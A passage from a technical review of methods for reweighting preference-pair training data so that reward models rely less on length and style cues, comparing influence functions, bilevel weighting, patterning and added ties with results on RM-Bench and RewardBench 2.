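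An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, the detector also has to flag about a third of the unflipped pairs. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs, or one in seven, are then planted errors. For sycophancy, the share is about one in sixteen. Some of the other flagged pairs probably have natural labelling errors, but deleting every flagged pair would discard many sound judgements.

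The comparison also omits an obvious baseline based on response length. In every pair flipped for length, the chosen response is the longer one. Judging by the flip rate, a rule that flags all pairs with a longer chosen response would have an AUC of roughly 0.64, higher than that of every alternative in the table. Ranking pairs by the size of the length difference might do better. Sycophancy is the more informative test, because a word count can't detect it.

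### How the trusted set changes the answer

Min and colleagues built the trusted set for length from held-out pairs where the original annotators had chosen the shorter response. Nobody rechecked those labels, so the set resembles the last row of the four-group table. Its labels all favor the shorter response, so using it will tend to flag long responses whether or not they are better.

Switching the trusted set to held-out pairs with a longer chosen response lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. The detector now rated the flipped pairs as less harmful than the unflipped ones in about 80% of comparisons. Both trusted sets came from the same annotators and dataset, and differed only in which response was longer.

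The size of the trusted set mattered much less. Around 50 pairs were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the trusted pairs had to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has newer responses and more varied prompts, the AUC for length was 0.620, even though the chosen response was again the shorter one.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Four annotators, two of them members of the research team, judged pairs from the original dataset without seeing its labels. Among the 100 pairs that the length-based trusted set ranked as most harmful, they disagreed with the label in 47, agreed in 38 and saw no difference in 15. For 100 random pairs, the figures were 13, 69 and 18. With the sycophancy set, they disagreed with 55 of the flagged labels and 33 of the random ones. Random pairs with equally large length differences would have been a fairer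 control for length, because they would have shown whether influence finds errors better than length alone.

Finding bad labels should lead to a better reward model, and here the evidence is weaker. Min and colleagues swapped the labels of the most harmful pairs and retrained:

| Training data | Held-out pairs, shorter response chosen | Held-out pairs, longer response chosen | All held-out pairs |
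|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Most harmful 9.84% of labels swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of pairs. None of the three models beats guessing overall, which suggests that something went wrong in training or evaluation. Swapping labels moved the model towards shorter responses without making it much more accurate. The first column is also a biased test, since those pairs were used to choose which labels to swap. The sycophancy results look better. Accuracy over all held-out pairs rose from about 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels, but there were only 321 such pairs.

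Another experiment used a trusted set that was not selected by length. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who slightly dislikes verbosity and five non-experts who like it, all scoring the same responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The non-experts' labels agreed with the expert's about 73% of the time. The researchers sorted the non-experts' labels into helpful and harmful ones by their influence on 432 expert-labelled pairs, then fitted new weights for the four qualities to that split. Agreement rose by 15.8 percentage points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2. The simulation suggests that expert labels can reveal a preference for verbosity, though real experts and non-experts would also disagree about how correct a response is.

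The calculation is practical at this scale. Each pair's gradient has 42 million entries, even with LoRA. Min and colleagues compressed it to about 65,000 entries and used an approximation that replaces the inverse of $H$ with products of gradients. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences took another 92 seconds. The compressed gradients can be reused with a different trusted set, so trying several sets adds very little computing time.

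### Pruning with a random trusted set

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested the more ordinary case of a trusted set sampled at random from held-out data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, estimated each pair's influence on 100 held-out pairs, removed the most harmful ones and retrained from scratch. The best result came from removing 10% of the training pairs, which raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

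The third row of the four-group table would predict this small gain. The held-out labels came from the same crowd workers as the training labels, so they could expose pairs that are unusual for that crowd but not habits the whole crowd shares. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did not test for shortcuts. To save computation, they also left out the posts being summarised, so their model could judge how a summary reads but not whether it was accurate.

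They also tested gradient similarity, which takes less compute because it drops $H$ from the formula and compares the two gradients directly. It was better than influence functions at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing its top 30% brought the reward model down to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. But at finding harmful pairs, gradient similarity did no better than random removal. Down-weighting depends on finding the harmful pairs, so the curvature term may be worth the extra compute.

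### Learning all the weights together

Influence describes a small change to one pair. Reweighting a whole dataset changes thousands of pairs at once, and each change alters the influence of the others. Researchers therefore state the task as a two-level problem:

$$\min_w\; L\bigl(\theta^*(w)\bigr)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The inner level trains a model on the weighted pairs. The outer level picks the weights that give this model the lowest loss on the trusted set. The slope of the outer loss with respect to $w_i$ is the influence of pair $i$, so one round of influence-based reweighting is a single step towards the solution. Solving the full problem means training, computing the influences, adjusting the weights and training again.

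*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) proves that when data is unlimited and both levels of the optimization use the same loss, an ideal weight for each example is the frequency of that kind of example in the trusted data divided by its frequency in the training data. These weights give the training set the same distribution as the trusted set. If the longer response wins 60% of the trusted pairs, it will also win 60% of the reweighted pairs, whatever the reason.

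Retraining a large model after every adjustment to the example weights takes too much compute, so people usually update the model and the weights side by side. Ivanova and Ablin show that this can fail badly. If the weights change much faster than the model, nearly all the weight goes to the few examples whose gradients currently point most directly towards a lower trusted loss. They tested a small regression problem with two clusters of training points, only one of them relevant to the trusted set. Retraining after every adjustment spread the weight almost evenly over the relevant cluster, while side-by-side updates kept only a few points and produced a model that generalised poorly. On preference data, the few pairs kept would include some mislabelled ones, each with enormous influence. Updating the weights more slowly reduces the problem. The proofs assume a simpler kind of loss than a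 neural network has.

### Weighting mixed data for reward models

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (October 2026) apply two-level weighting to reward models on a much larger scale. They split each training run into a few segments, usually ten. After each segment, they compute exactly how changing each pair's weight would affect the trusted loss, by differentiating through every training step in the segment, then update the weights. This is a compromise between retraining in full and updating after every step. Differentiating through single steps gave significantly worse results, which they think may explain some earlier failures of reweighting.

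Most of the training data consists of 155,577 comparisons by visitors to Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. In one experiment, the trusted set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified annotators or checked against known solutions. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained without weights had a loss of 0.663 on separate test pairs of the same kind, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts even odds. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

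Driss and colleagues also tested the procedure on poor data. When they mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators, the procedure lowered the weights of those votes, and in most cases the damage disappeared. They also replaced human labels with labels from a language model, which agreed with the humans 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human ones produced a worse model than the human labels alone when the data was unweighted, but a better one when it was weighted.

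The trusted pairs could also have gone straight into the training data. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses and found that splitting the pairs between them worked best at every budget, with 250 pairs guiding the weights and the rest used for training.

One run on 77,000 pairs took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a better trade-off between compute and loss than the alternatives. To avoid repeating that work for every model, Driss and colleagues also learned a 4,609-parameter formula that computes a pair's weight from text embeddings (numerical summaries) of the prompt and the two responses. They fitted it with the 0.5-billion-parameter model on a subset of the data, and it still helped on the full dataset and with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

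The formula adds separate contributions from the prompt and each response. It can therefore favour a topic or a style, but it cannot directly represent whether a response is wrong *for this prompt*. Its success on science and code questions may come largely from favouring relevant topics, which would be useful but would not remove a shortcut.

Learning a separate weight for every pair carries a different risk, which is that the weights overfit to the trusted pairs. With 155,577 weights and a trusted set of 3,000 expert-level prompts, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the trusted set.

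Only the study's audit of response lengths bears directly on a shortcut. It covers three simpler methods, which score each pair's contribution to the trusted loss and keep only the best pairs. In the full Arena data, the chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs. Among the 10% of pairs each method ranked best, that share was 45.3% for TRAK, 57.2% for influence functions and 80.6% for TracIn. The models trained on these selections had losses of 1.02, 1.76 and 1.74 respectively, far worse than a model would get by giving the two responses in every pair even odds. When the methods kept 90% of the pairs, the shares were close to that of the full data and the losses fell below 0.65.

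The audit shows that selecting pairs by their effect on a trusted set can create a strong new association between length and the label, this time in favour of short answers. Driss and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether the skew in length caused the high losses. They did not report the same audit for their own learned weights, or test any of the models on pairs where style and quality favour different answers.

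Their theoretical analysis comes closer to the problem of shortcuts. In a linear regression, half the training labels contain a small error that depends on an irrelevant feature, much as a rater's choice might depend on length. With enough data, the best weighting isolates the clean examples and recovers the right rule, while ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the trusted set does not. But the analysis assumes that the trusted labels are correct, that the irrelevant feature is independent of the true answer, and that the method can search every possible subset of the data.

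The outer goal can be something other than a loss on trusted labels. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots in the right order, and the median rank correlation over nine tests rose from 0.83 to 0.95. A developer could use the same method to penalise a model for changing its preference when headings are removed, which would target a known cue directly.

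### Doing without a trusted set

Clean preference labels are expensive, so Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) replace them with a consistency test in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They work with DPO, where the margin comes from the policy's own probabilities. A small network computes each pair's weight from that margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. To train this network, they translate prompts from English into Chinese and back. The network learns weights that make the model prefer the same response under the original and back-translated prompts. Only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident count.

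They flipped 20, 30 or 40% of the labels at random in two datasets, one of summaries (TL;DR) and one of dialogues (HH), and trained Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 then compared the answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by standard DPO. The last column shows the same weighting network trained on clean trusted labels:

| Data, share of labels flipped | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Win rate, consistency test | Win rate, trusted labels |
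|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% | 39.0% |

A win rate of 40.6% still means more wins than losses, because ties are common. The consistency test did about as well as clean labels, and clearly better at the lowest noise rate. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small trusted set may represent the full range of preferences poorly even when all its labels are right. At 40% noise on the dialogues, the weights hardly separated the flipped pairs from the others.

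These results don't carry over to shortcuts, because translating the prompt leaves the responses unchanged. A model that always prefers the longer response will make the same choice under both prompts and pass the test. The weights would then favour whatever keeps the model confident in its current ranking. This is consistent with an ablation in which setting each weight to the model's own predicted probability of the label, instead of learning it, did about as well in two of the six settings. That fixed rule is a soft version of keeping low-loss pairs, which strengthens a shortcut once the model relies on it.

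The method's theory is broader than its experiments. Qu and colleagues prove that weights can cancel any systematic labelling error, provided the trusted set reveals the true odds of each preference, which a consistency test does not. The weight on one label relative to its opposite must equal the true odds divided by the observed odds. In the four-group illustration, raters preferred a short good answer to a long bad one by 20 to 15. If the true odds are 4 to 1, the pairs where raters preferred the short good answer need three times the weight of the pairs where they preferred the long bad one, which matches the weight of 1/3 that removed the length bias in that illustration.

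*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a similar scope. It also uses no trusted set, but it weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs. It models noise in the preferences as random flips or as uncertainty about close comparisons, neither of which favours a particular cue.

Translating or rewriting the responses as well could make a consistency test sensitive to style. Qu and colleagues decided against it because rewriting a response might change which one is better. DynaCF's deletion rules carry the same risk.

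## Can the weights be computed once, from a trained reward model?

RM-Bench could serve as a trusted set, because its makers checked which answers are right. Patterning uses it this way, but aims to lower the loss only on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, and to raise it on Easy pairs, where style favours the right one. Wang and colleagues compute the weights once, from a trained reward model, and keep them fixed while they train a second model on the same pairs.

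*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduced the method on much smaller problems. In one, transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that two different rules explained perfectly. Preference pairs are similarly ambiguous when the better response is always the longer one, because quality and length explain them equally well. Changing the mix of examples changed how many of the trained models followed each rule.

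### Measuring the effect of each pair

Patterning uses *susceptibility*, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for studying small language models. Susceptibility estimates how a measured quantity, here a benchmark loss, would change if one training pair had more weight. Wang and colleagues compute it in four steps.

1. They train a reward model from Gemma 2 9B with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, in one pass through a public dataset called Skywork-Reward-Preference. They compute weights for 74,508 of its pairs, leaving out 2,504 whose two responses became identical when the length limit cut them off.
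2. Starting from the trained parameters, they keep training but add random noise at every step and pull the parameters back towards the starting point. Every 30 steps they record the state of the model. Four runs with 100 recordings each give 400 slightly different reward models, which should all still fit the data well.
3. For each of these 400 variants, they compute the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each RM-Bench split.
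4. They calculate how the two kinds of loss vary together.

With $\phi_i$ for the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ for the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ for the average training loss, the susceptibility is a covariance with the sign reversed:

$$\chi_{ij}=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\phi_i,\;\ell_j-L\bigr)$$

Suppose the variants with an unusually high loss on one pair also tend to have a high loss on Hard pairs. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The extra weight penalizes variants that fit the pair badly, which also tend to do badly on Hard pairs.

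Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, explain how such covariances relate to influence functions. The influence formula uses the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$. This inverse doesn't exist if the loss is completely flat in some directions, as it usually is in a large network. Computing the covariance doesn't require the inverse. For simple models where the inverse exists, the two methods agree to a first approximation.

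### From a target to weights

The developer specifies a target $d\mu$, a list of the desired changes in the benchmark losses. Many different weightings could produce those changes, because there are thousands of pairs and only a few losses. Patterning picks the one that moves the weights least, measured by the sum of squared changes. If $\chi^\dagger$ is the matrix that does this (the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$), the weight of pair $j$ is

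$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Pairs that push the losses in the desired directions get a weight above 1, and pairs that push against them get a weight below 1.

The four-group illustration is simple enough to use influences in place of susceptibilities. Suppose the target is to raise the Easy loss by 0.05 and lower the Hard loss by 0.3:

| The chosen response is | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight |
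|---|---|---|---|
| better and longer | −0.13 | 0 | 0.95 |
| better and shorter | 0 | −2.14 | 1.30 |
| worse and longer | 0 | +2.86 | 0.60 |
| worse and shorter | +1.54 | 0 | 1.60 |

No pair here affects both losses, so each weight is easy to work out. The change in a pair's weight is its effect divided by the average squared effect over all pairs, times the target. That average is 0.128 for Easy and 2.14 for Hard. For a worse-and-longer pair, the change is 2.86 / 2.14 × (−0.3) = −0.4, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.6.

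Retraining with these weights lowers the length coefficient from 1.10 to 0.45 and raises the quality coefficient from 1.39 to 1.51. The Easy loss rises by 0.05, as intended, and the Hard loss falls by 0.26, slightly less than the target.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of this kind of target. Worse-and-shorter pairs are plain labelling errors, but their weight goes up because they raise the Easy loss. If the target had lowered the Hard loss by 0.3 and left the Easy loss alone, the quality coefficient would have risen to 1.77, but the length coefficient would have fallen only to 0.71.

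Wang and colleagues' main target for Easy, Normal and Hard is (2, −1, −2), with a strength of 250. After allowing for the sampler's settings, this amounts to raising the Easy loss by about 2 and lowering the Hard loss by about 2. Those changes are as large as the losses, so a formula based on small changes can't predict the outcome. They used the formula only to find a direction, and chose the target and strength by trying several.

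### Negative weights

Such a strong target can push weights below zero. In the illustration, a target of −0.9 for the Hard loss would give the worse-and-longer pairs a weight of −0.2. With the main target, 5.3% of the weights in the real data are negative, or about 3,950 pairs.

Training directly on a negative weight is risky. A pair's loss has no upper limit, so the optimiser could keep lowering the total loss by making that pair's margin ever more negative. Wang and colleagues avoid this by swapping the pair's labels and dropping the minus sign. Training still lowers the margin, but the gradient shrinks once the model ranks the pair the other way round.

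Swapping a pair also changes the size of its gradient. At a margin of 2, applying a weight of −0.2 directly would push the margin down with a gradient of size 0.2 × 0.119, or 0.024. Swapping the pair instead gives 0.2 × 0.881, or 0.176, which is over seven times as large. Swapping therefore most strongly affects the pairs that the model already fits confidently. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and say they are still looking for a better one. Setting negative weights to zero would be a simple alternative to test.

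In the illustration, swapping a worse-and-longer pair corrects a wrong label. But the formula uses only the pair's effect on the benchmark losses, not whether the label is right, so it can also reverse correct labels.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues also tried a fifteen-part target, which treats the three splits separately in each of five domains: chat, code, mathematics, dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In each domain, it raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss by the same amount and holds the Normal loss steady. A milder three-part target came from the same search as the main one. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five seeds, with the change from the unweighted model in brackets:

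| Target | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part | 73.6 (−14.0) | 69.1 (−1.5) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Three-part, milder | 80.8 (−6.8) | 69.8 (−0.8) | 51.5 (+9.2) | 67.4 (+0.5) | 77.2 (−0.2) |
| Fifteen-part | 82.0 (−5.6) | 71.2 (+0.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

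The gains on Hard are far larger than the variation between seeds (standard error 1.2 points for both the main and the fifteen-part target). Gentler training or random changes to the weights would be unlikely to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy by the same amount, so the choice of pairs matters.

The odds calculation used for DynaCF gives a rough measure of the effect on style bias. Unfavourable style divided the unweighted model's odds of ranking the right answer first by 3.3. That factor fell to 1.7 with the three-part target and to 2.2 with the other two. With DynaCF's 4B model, it fell from 4.1 to 3.6. The base models and training data differ, but patterning seems to weaken the reliance on style much more than DynaCF does. Normal accuracy hardly moved, so patterning does little to improve the model's judgement when style is matched.

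The milder target may be the best choice in practice. It gives two thirds of the main target's gain on Hard with no measurable loss on RewardBench 2.

The average gains varied widely by domain. With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points in chat and 13.7 in mathematics, but only 0.3 in code. Even with the fifteen-part target, which gave code a stronger push than any other domain, Hard accuracy in code rose by only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

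In chat, the main target brought Easy and Hard accuracy to almost the same level, 65.5% and 65.9%. A model that ignored style should also score about the same on Normal pairs, but accuracy there was 74.3%. Style may still affect the rewards, favouring the longer response on some prompts and the shorter one on others. Or answers in different styles may be harder to compare because the concise versions leave out some of the content.

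### The short-refusal failure

The main target did the most damage on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the right response helps the user and the wrong one refuses. Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 89.1%, so the model had switched from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones in this domain.

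A helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs that contrast the two. They searched the dataset for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared average weights. Pairs in which only the chosen response was a refusal averaged 0.96, close to the dataset average of 0.97. Pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal averaged 0.51.

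The weights were lowest, averaging 0.27, for 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was at least twice as long. Of these pairs, 27.3% had negative weights, so the second model trained on about 580 of them with the labels reversed. In one of them, a prompt framed as erotic fan fiction asks only how two characters could safely put out a campfire. The chosen response explains how, and the rejected one refuses.

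Nearly all of these pairs came from the part of the WildGuard data whose prompts sound harmful but aren't, so their labels are mostly right. They are good examples of correct labels that a cue also predicts. Patterning reduced their influence because they teach the model that long answers beat short ones. Length accounts for about 60% of the drop, since other pairs whose chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56.

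To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained with five seeds:

| Change from the unweighted model | Main target | Main target, 2,112 weights reset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, Easy | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Harmless requests, Normal | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| Harmless requests, Hard | +14.2 | +17.9 |
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 | −10.9 |
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 |
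| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Resetting less than 3% of the weights removed about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard. It also raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from slightly below the unweighted model's to about 1.3 points above it. This is strong evidence that these pairs caused most of the failure. It also shows a practical advantage of weighting each pair, which is that a developer can look up which pairs changed and undo a mistake.

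The remaining 13-point loss may come from the low weights on other pairs with long chosen responses. The RewardBench 2 average fell by the same 1.4 points with and without the reset, so a developer who looked only at overall scores would not have noticed that the model had become much worse at recognising when a refusal is wrong.

### What the finer target changed

The fifteen-part target avoids this failure without a manual reset. Easy accuracy on the harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, because the target limits how far the loss in each domain should move. The short-refusal pairs no longer stand out from the rest of the dataset.

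However, the finer target changes the data much more. The standard deviation of the weights rises from 0.56 to 0.92, and 18.1% of them are negative, so the second model trains on about 13,500 reversed pairs. It seems unlikely that so many labels were wrong in a curated dataset.

Estimation error may account for some of these swaps. When two benchmark losses respond to the training pairs in nearly the same way, changing one without the other requires large changes in the weights, and the pseudo-inverse magnifies any error in the small difference between them. With fifteen losses, it is more likely that some will be this similar. Wang and colleagues note that the pseudo-inverse can be a poor estimate even when the susceptibilities are estimated well, and that a standard correction called ridge regularization would help. They did not test whether it changes their results.

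The finer target also lowers the weights of Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30% of the pairs. An instruction-tuned model wrote its chosen responses and an untuned model wrote the rejected ones. According to the susceptibilities, giving these pairs more weight would lower most of the benchmark losses but help Easy pairs more than Hard ones, which conflicts with the target. Patterning can therefore discard useful data because its benefits don't match the target. This might partly explain the 4.3-point drop on RewardBench 2. However, some of the rejected responses that Wang and colleagues print contain stray formatting markers, so a reward model could fit those pairs without judging the content.

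The result for OffsetBias, a set of 8,304 pairs that other researchers built to counter style bias, is more reassuring. Patterning gave these pairs more weight than average, although nothing in the calculation identifies their source.

### Would a word count do as well?

The weights for the main target tend to be lower when the chosen response is longer, with a correlation of −0.23 between the weight and the difference in word count. A linear rule based on word count would explain only about 5% of the variation in the weights. Correlations with bullets, numbered lists and headings almost disappear among pairs of similar length, so the main target seems to act mostly on length, even though RM-Bench varies formatting too. For the fifteen-part target, even the correlation with length is close to zero.

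Wang and colleagues' length-only weights, which reversed the length bias, were meant to test whether the rest of the variation matters. These accuracies come from single runs:

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, main target | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only model lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for patterning. The unweighted model scored 74.0%, well below the five-seed average of 77.4%, so these runs should only be compared with one another.

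Patterning's win is less clear than it looks because the length-only weights were very aggressive. Wang and colleagues describe them as calibrated to the scale of patterning's weights, but in their formula the weight falls by 2.47 for each standard deviation by which the chosen response's length advantage exceeds the average. A line with the same spread as patterning's weights would fall by only 0.56. The length-only weight turns negative at 0.4 standard deviations above the average, so every pair between there and the cut-off at one standard deviation has its labels swapped. Pairs beyond the cut-off keep a weight of 1.

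Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline and that a gentler version might give a better balance. In the four-group illustration, a well-chosen weight based only on length removed the bias without reducing the quality coefficient. The experiment rules out one crude use of word counts, but a tuned version would need almost no compute and remains a serious alternative.

### Reusing the weights on other models

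Wang and colleagues took the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B and used them to train three other reward models, again with five seeds. The figures are changes in percentage points from each model's own unweighted version:

| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three-part | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen-part | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
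| Gemma 2 27B | Three-part | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen-part | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-part | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen-part | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma 2 family, the three-part weights work about as well on the other two models as on the one that produced them. On Llama, the gains on Hard are less than twice their standard errors, so they could be noise. Llama had plenty of bias to remove, since it scored 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard when trained without weights.

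Wang and colleagues see the transfer as a sign that the weights capture something about the data and not just about one model, but the Llama results limit that claim. If the weights only marked which pairs are spurious, they should have helped any model with a strong style bias. With the fifteen-part target, Llama had the full loss on RewardBench 2 and almost none of the benefit. Which pairs teach a shortcut seems to depend partly on the model, or on how it was trained. Llama's learning rate was five times that of Gemma 2 9B, but the other two Gemma models had rates 4 and 2.5 times that of Gemma 2 9B, and the weights worked on both.

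### Cost and reliability of the sampling

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and every new target requires another full training run. Evaluation probably accounts for most of that time, because measuring every pair's loss for 400 variants takes 400 passes through the dataset, while the sampler's 12,000 steps of 16 pairs each amount to less than three. Kreer and colleagues give the same explanation for the compute their method needs, which grows with the number of samples, the amount of data and the size of the model.

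A developer can compute the weights once and reuse them for several models from one family. Computing them on the 2B model and using them on the 27B model would save more compute, but Wang and colleagues only tested weights from the 9B model.

It is also unclear how well the 400 variants represent the intended models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the same kind of sampling in a 1-billion-parameter language model. With a standard pull towards the starting point, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information from the data.

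Ji and colleagues did not test the Gemma reward model. Wang and colleagues chose their own settings for the sampler, and they say that theory offers little assurance that their samples follow the intended distribution. The retraining results don't depend on this, because they measure the weights' effect directly. But if the sampling is unreliable, there is less reason to expect the same procedure to work on another model or bias without a new search for good settings. Reporting the accuracy of the 400 variants on the training pairs would show whether they still behave like the original reward model.

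### RM-Bench sets the target and measures the result

Wang and colleagues use RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to measure the improvement. This overlap is less serious than training on the test set, because the reward model never trains on RM-Bench's responses. With the three-part target, each pair's weight depends on RM-Bench only through that pair's effect on three average losses, so the model can't have memorised individual answers.

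The weights could still be specific to RM-Bench's prompts, or to the way GPT-4o rewrites answers into different styles. Computing the susceptibilities on half the prompts and testing on the other half would check for the first problem. Checking for the second would require a benchmark whose style variations come from other writers.

RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the targets and strengths. They would have been less likely to report a target with a large loss there, so the 1.4-point loss may be an underestimate. The fifteen-part target improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, as one would expect if the weights partly fit RM-Bench itself.

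### Do fixed weights contradict DynaCF?

DynaCF was less accurate than the plain loss on Hard pairs when Liu, Miao and colleagues computed its sensitivity scores only once. Accuracy was 38.5% with scores from the model before training and 40.2% with scores computed after the first 5% of steps. Patterning also computes its weights once, but it raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points.

The two results are compatible because the scores came from models at very different stages of training. Even after 5% of the steps, DynaCF's model had seen at most about 2,000 pairs, probably too few to show which shortcuts it would later rely on. Patterning measures a fully trained model.

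The transfer results are further evidence that the weights don't have to be recomputed as the model trains. The 2B and 27B Gemma models trained with preference-pair weights from a different network, and their reliance on style still fell sharply.

Recomputing the weights may nonetheless help DynaCF for reasons specific to that method. When Liu, Miao and colleagues updated the scores less often, apparently every 20% of the run, Hard accuracy was 44.1%, and it rose steadily as the updates became more frequent. Even at that interval, most of the scores came from a model well past its first steps, so the model's maturity alone probably doesn't explain the remaining gap of almost 6 points. One possible reason is that DynaCF's weights depend on the scale of the rewards, which changes during training. However, these are single runs, and the smaller differences between update intervals could be noise.

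Fixed and dynamic weights also fail in different ways. DynaCF's weights recover as the model relies less on a cue, which prevents overcorrection but keeps the method from removing that reliance completely. Patterning's weights stay the same as the model changes, so they can remove more of the bias but can also reverse it, as they did for harmless requests. A developer could limit this by measuring the susceptibilities again after retraining and correcting the weights, but each round would take another 2,000 GPU-hours. Wang and Murfet describe a version that adjusts the data during training, but leave it to future work.

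Computing patterning's weights from a reward model that has completed only 5% of its training would test the explanation directly. If maturity is what matters, those weights should work much worse than weights from the finished model.

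## Does down-weighting work better than other remedies?

Down-weighting changes how much each existing pair counts. A developer can instead add new pairs, penalise the reward model for following a cue, edit the trained model's internal activations, or collect better data.

### Adding ties

A *tie* is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in surface cues, such as an answer with headings and the same answer without them. The developer labels one of the two as chosen at random. If the reward model gives the pair a margin of $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

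$$-\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of zero, and its slope is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. At a margin of 1, the slope is 0.23, which pulls the margin back towards zero.

In the four-group illustration, adding ties that differ only in length gives these coefficients:

| Ties added per 100 pairs | Quality coefficient | Length coefficient |
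|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 0.06 |

Ties pull the length coefficient toward zero but not past it, so they cannot reverse the bias as a weight of 0.1 on all longer-chosen pairs did. However, they leave the wrong labels in place. Down-weighting the pairs whose chosen response was worse and longer raised the quality coefficient to 2.48, which adding any number of ties would not do.

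The advantage of ties is clearest when counter-shortcut pairs are missing. Suppose the better response is the longer one in all 65 comparisons, and the raters pick it 60 times. However they are weighted, these pairs determine only the sum of the quality and length coefficients, here 2.48. Adding ties makes the length coefficient zero and the quality coefficient 2.48. In this simple model, a single tie is enough if training runs long enough.

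All this assumes the two responses really are equally good. If shortening a response also lowers its quality by a tenth of a unit, the ties push $0.1a+b$, rather than $b$, towards zero, and the model learns to penalise length slightly.

### Where the ties come from

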